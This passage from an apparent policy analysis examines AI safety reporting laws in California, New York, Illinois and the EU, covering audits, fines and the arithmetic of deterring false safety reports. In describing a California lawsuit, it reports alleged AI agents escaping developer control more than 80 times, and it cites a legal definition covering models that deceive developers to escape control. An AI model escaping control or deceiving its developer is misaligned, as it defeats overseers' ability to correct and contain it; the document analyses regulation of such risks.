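The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500m in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and Goodwin (2025) explain, SB 53 requires such a company to do the following:

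- Publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model that gives the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough.
- Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

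The company also must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework. The Act, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. An inflated leaderboard score like the one Meta advertised for Llama 4 would therefore probably fall outside SB 53, though general laws against deceptive business practices might cover it.

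California's legislators softened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum fine from $10m to $1m and made the internal-use summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also exempted statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a wrong number in a report isn't enough for a fine. The committee says an earlier draft would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

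The European Union sets much higher fines. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, on grounds that include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail for the most capable models. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models and generally update the reports on their own most capable ones at least every six months.

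| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
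| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m |

New York's fines and deadline are those that Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced on signing the Act in December 2025.

### Who checks the reports

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two laws. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, sets out the details.

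Under that text, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section on the safety framework, reports on new models, quarterly summaries and the ban on false statements. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Incident reports are covered in a different section, so the yearly audit doesn't have to include them.

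The text does not require the auditor to check every report or repeat any test. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally allow sampling, and state whether the developer has "substantially complied". Suppose a developer releases four models in a year and makes 20 safety claims about each. If the auditor compares 8 of the 80 claims with the test records, each claim has only a 10% chance of being checked, even though the developer is certain to be audited. If the auditor reads only policies and minutes, the audit rate for test results is zero. The auditor must disclose its methods and what it reviewed, so readers should be able to tell these cases apart.

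The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. The fine for not having an audit is capped at $1m for a first violation. A developer hiding a lie worth $20m might therefore prefer to skip the audit and accept the fine, although regulators and customers would notice.

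On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq describes as the first in the nation to govern who may conduct AI audits. AB 1405 requires auditors that assess compliance with state law to register with the state. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months. The state can remove auditors that break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Newsom later ordered the state to open the register in 2027, two years before registration becomes mandatory.

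SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to get an audit. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model, which gives developers some reason to buy one. Registration may raise the detection rate by excluding weak or conflicted auditors, but it does not directly raise the audit rate.

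In November, a panel of four experts recommended going further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Having the state assign evaluations would relieve some of that pressure, much as it did in Gujarat. But these are recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until December 7.

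### Federal promises without federal fines

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described Congress as deadlocked. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, thought a national law with mandatory safety standards might come in early 2027, after a new Congress takes office.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models with internal controls, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have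 a board committee oversee the results.

The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That assessment could uncover a false report, but the accord mentions neither the accuracy of published test results nor the frequency of audits. It also sets no penalty. A company that broke its promise would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving the public. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

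### The enforcement record to December 2026

California had announced no fine under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified that language before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

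The July break-in at Hugging Face then exposed a gap in the law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define a critical safety incident identically, using four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state emergency official later told a hearing the hack "did not meet the threshold".

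OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Because the law's reporting rule did not apply to the incident, a higher fine would not have required OpenAI to report it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, and his office then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was also escalating a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

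On November 16, Bonta sued. He relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law instead of SB 53's own penalty section. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several allegations about what OpenAI told others:

- **To the public.** OpenAI said that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state calls these assurances misleading and says that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies.
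- **To the attorney general.** OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

The allegations about OpenAI's public assurances come closest to misreporting after the fact. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs and kept assuring the public, it misreported, but if it missed them, its assurances may have been honest mistakes.

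OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

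Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. Both states have therefore used general laws about deception, which apply to a company's public statements even if no AI law requires the company to make them.

### How far a $1m fine goes

The honesty condition for a single report gives the required audit rate as g / (d × F). If the fine is the only penalty, this is

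20 / (0.8 × 1) = 25,

or 2,500%. Even if the auditor checks every report, a lying developer expects to lose $0.8m and gains $20m. Exposure would have to cost $25m in total, so the developer must stand to lose another $24m in trust, access, sales or liability. The table varies the gain and the detection rate.

| Gain from lying | Detection rate | Audit rate needed with the fine alone | Other losses needed if every report is audited | Other losses needed if one in four is audited |
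|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | 80% | 63% | None | $1.5m |
| $2m | 80% | 250% | $1.5m | $9m |
| $20m | 100% | 2,000% | $19m | $79m |
| $20m | 80% | 2,500% | $24m | $99m |
| $20m | 40% | 5,000% | $49m | $199m |
| $200m | 80% | 25,000% | $249m | $999m |

With an 80% detection rate, the fine alone deters only lies worth up to $0.8m. The $10m maximum fine in the earlier version of SB 53 would have raised that limit to $8m, still well short of $20m.

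These figures assume that every exposed lie leads to the maximum fine. In practice, an auditor might show that a published score is wrong while the state fails to show that the company acted in bad faith. If only half of exposed lies led to the maximum fine, the average fine per exposed lie would be $0.5m. That hardly changes the result for a $20m lie, because even the maximum fine provides very little of the deterrence needed.

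The other losses could be large enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the relationship, $24m today equals about $2.7m at each later release. A developer audited on one report in four would have to lose $11m per release. A false safety report could easily cost a company with billions in sales that much, provided customers learn of it and can switch to a competitor.

Customers are least likely to learn of a lie in the quarterly summaries about internal models. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. An agency that caught a false report might settle the matter privately, and the developer would keep its reputation. The $1m fine could then be most of the penalty, even though the most capable models may be in use only inside the company.

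European fines could deter a developer from telling a lie that would gain it $20m. If the developer has a turnover of $10bn, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $300m, and the audit rate needed to deter the lie falls to about 8%. If the European Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the required rate would rise to 83%. But the Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, and they don't cover every misleading sentence in a blog post or system card.

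### One lie, several violations

The state laws set fines per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. SB 53's penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), ties the amount to the severity of the violation but doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer repeated the same false result in a system card, a quarterly summary, a statement about its framework and a letter to the state, and a court counted four violations, the maximum fine would be $4m and the required audit rate would fall to 625%. For fines alone to deter the lie, the court would have to count 25 violations if the auditor checks every report, or 100 if it checks one in four.

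In Illinois, nine violations might be enough if the auditor checks every report, since $1m for the first and $3m for each of the other eight add up to $25m. This assumes a court would count the other eight as "subsequent" violations even if all nine were in the same case. If "subsequent" means after an earlier judgment, it would take 25 violations in Illinois too.

How violations are counted matters even more in the suit against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Together, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 for 80 violations and $25m for 5,000. A court could reach 5,000 if it counted each time a customer received a misleading assurance. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties for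 deceptive marketing, at $1,250 per violation. Small fines per violation can therefore add up to a large penalty, but a developer can't easily predict the total.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This remedy, called disgorgement, helps because it grows with the gain. In the running example, a developer that repaid its $20m gain and paid a $1m fine would lose $21m. With an 80% detection rate, the expected loss is $16.8m even if an audit is certain, which is still less than the gain. Auditors would have to expose just over 95% of lies to deter the developer from lying. If the penalty were twice the gain plus $1m, an audit rate of 61% would be enough.

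### What the higher fine for repeat violations adds

If the auditor checks every report and exposes 80% of lies, Illinois's $3m fine for later violations can deter lies worth up to $2.4m to the developer, compared with $0.8m for a first violation. This helps against small, repeated misstatements, but it can't deter a second lie worth $20m, which would still earn the developer $17.6m on average after the fine.

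The higher fine does little to deter a first lie either. Suppose every result is unsafe, the auditor checks every report and the discount factor is 0.9. A developer that expects to keep lying loses only about $1.8m in present value by moving to the higher fine, because it would probably be caught and moved there soon anyway. Being caught for the first time therefore costs it about $2.8m instead of $1m. The loss from moving to the higher fine would be smaller still for a developer that planned to lie only once.

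The escalation that Blundell and colleagues studied in air pollution was stronger because a plant's record also put it in a category that most plants found costly. Illinois could get a similar effect by requiring that, after a proven false report, every claim in the developer's next few releases be audited. An annual audit that samples the same share of claims regardless of the developer's record would not have this effect.

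### The risks of larger penalties

The arithmetic strongly supports larger penalties, particularly in Illinois, where auditors will have to keep checking even if they rarely find anything. Without that duty, auditors might respond to a higher penalty by auditing less. But a larger penalty also changes what a developer does before it writes a report.

SB 53 bans any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even in an interview, so a company that feared a $100m fine might say only what the law requires. It might also promise less, because SB 53 fines developers that break their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. Higher fines alone would encourage vaguer plans, which would be harder to audit.

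A higher penalty for false reports can discourage testing, because a developer that hasn't tested a model can truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of revealing a problem that costs $20m to repair. With a $1m fine and one report in four audited, a developer that is willing to lie expects to lose only $60,000 by running the test. If the penalty is large enough to make it report honestly, the test costs it an average of $6m in repairs. Customers, insurers and the fear of an accident still give it reasons to test.

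Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that laws requiring companies to report risk assessments, without setting minimum standards for them, reward companies for assessing less, or less rigorously. This objection applies to SB 53, which lets each company write its own framework. California's proposed baseline standards would help if they specify which tests a developer must run.

A developer that fears punishment for leaving something out may report defensively. It may list every trivial anomaly, so that officials struggle to find the important ones, or add so many qualifications that no reader could rely on a result. Both practices are legal. Illinois's draft requires machine-readable summaries, which should make long reports easier to search but can't make vague ones precise.

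A company's disclosures can also become evidence against it. California's complaint prominently cites the 80 losses of control that OpenAI had reported to the attorney general. If a court eventually fined OpenAI for those incidents, other developers might decide to keep less thorough records. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding the details, and ignoring such admissions would let a company protect itself by disclosing only part of what happened. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form, which would inform the government without punishing companies that look for problems. Such reports would be more useful for research into risks than for enforcement, because an auditor can't match an anonymous report with a particular developer's claim.

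More evidence would help governments balance these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that produces information about risks for later policies. On this view, it may be reasonable to accept a modest fine in exchange for early candour. But the information is only useful for policy if it is true, so a law that depends on companies' reports needs some way to deter harmful lies.

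A legislature could keep the fine low for honest mistakes and prompt corrections, and raise it sharply for statements the developer knew were false. Suppose a developer discovers an error in one of its published results, and an audit has a 20% chance of exposing it. If the fine is $1m whether the developer corrects the error or is caught, correcting it costs $1m for certain, while silence costs $0.2m on average. If the fine for knowingly leaving a false result in place is $100m, silence costs $20m on average, and the developer does better to correct the report. The good-faith exemption and the link between fines and severity already let officials treat a prompt correction leniently, but the $1m ceiling prevents them from treating a deliberate $20m lie as far worse.
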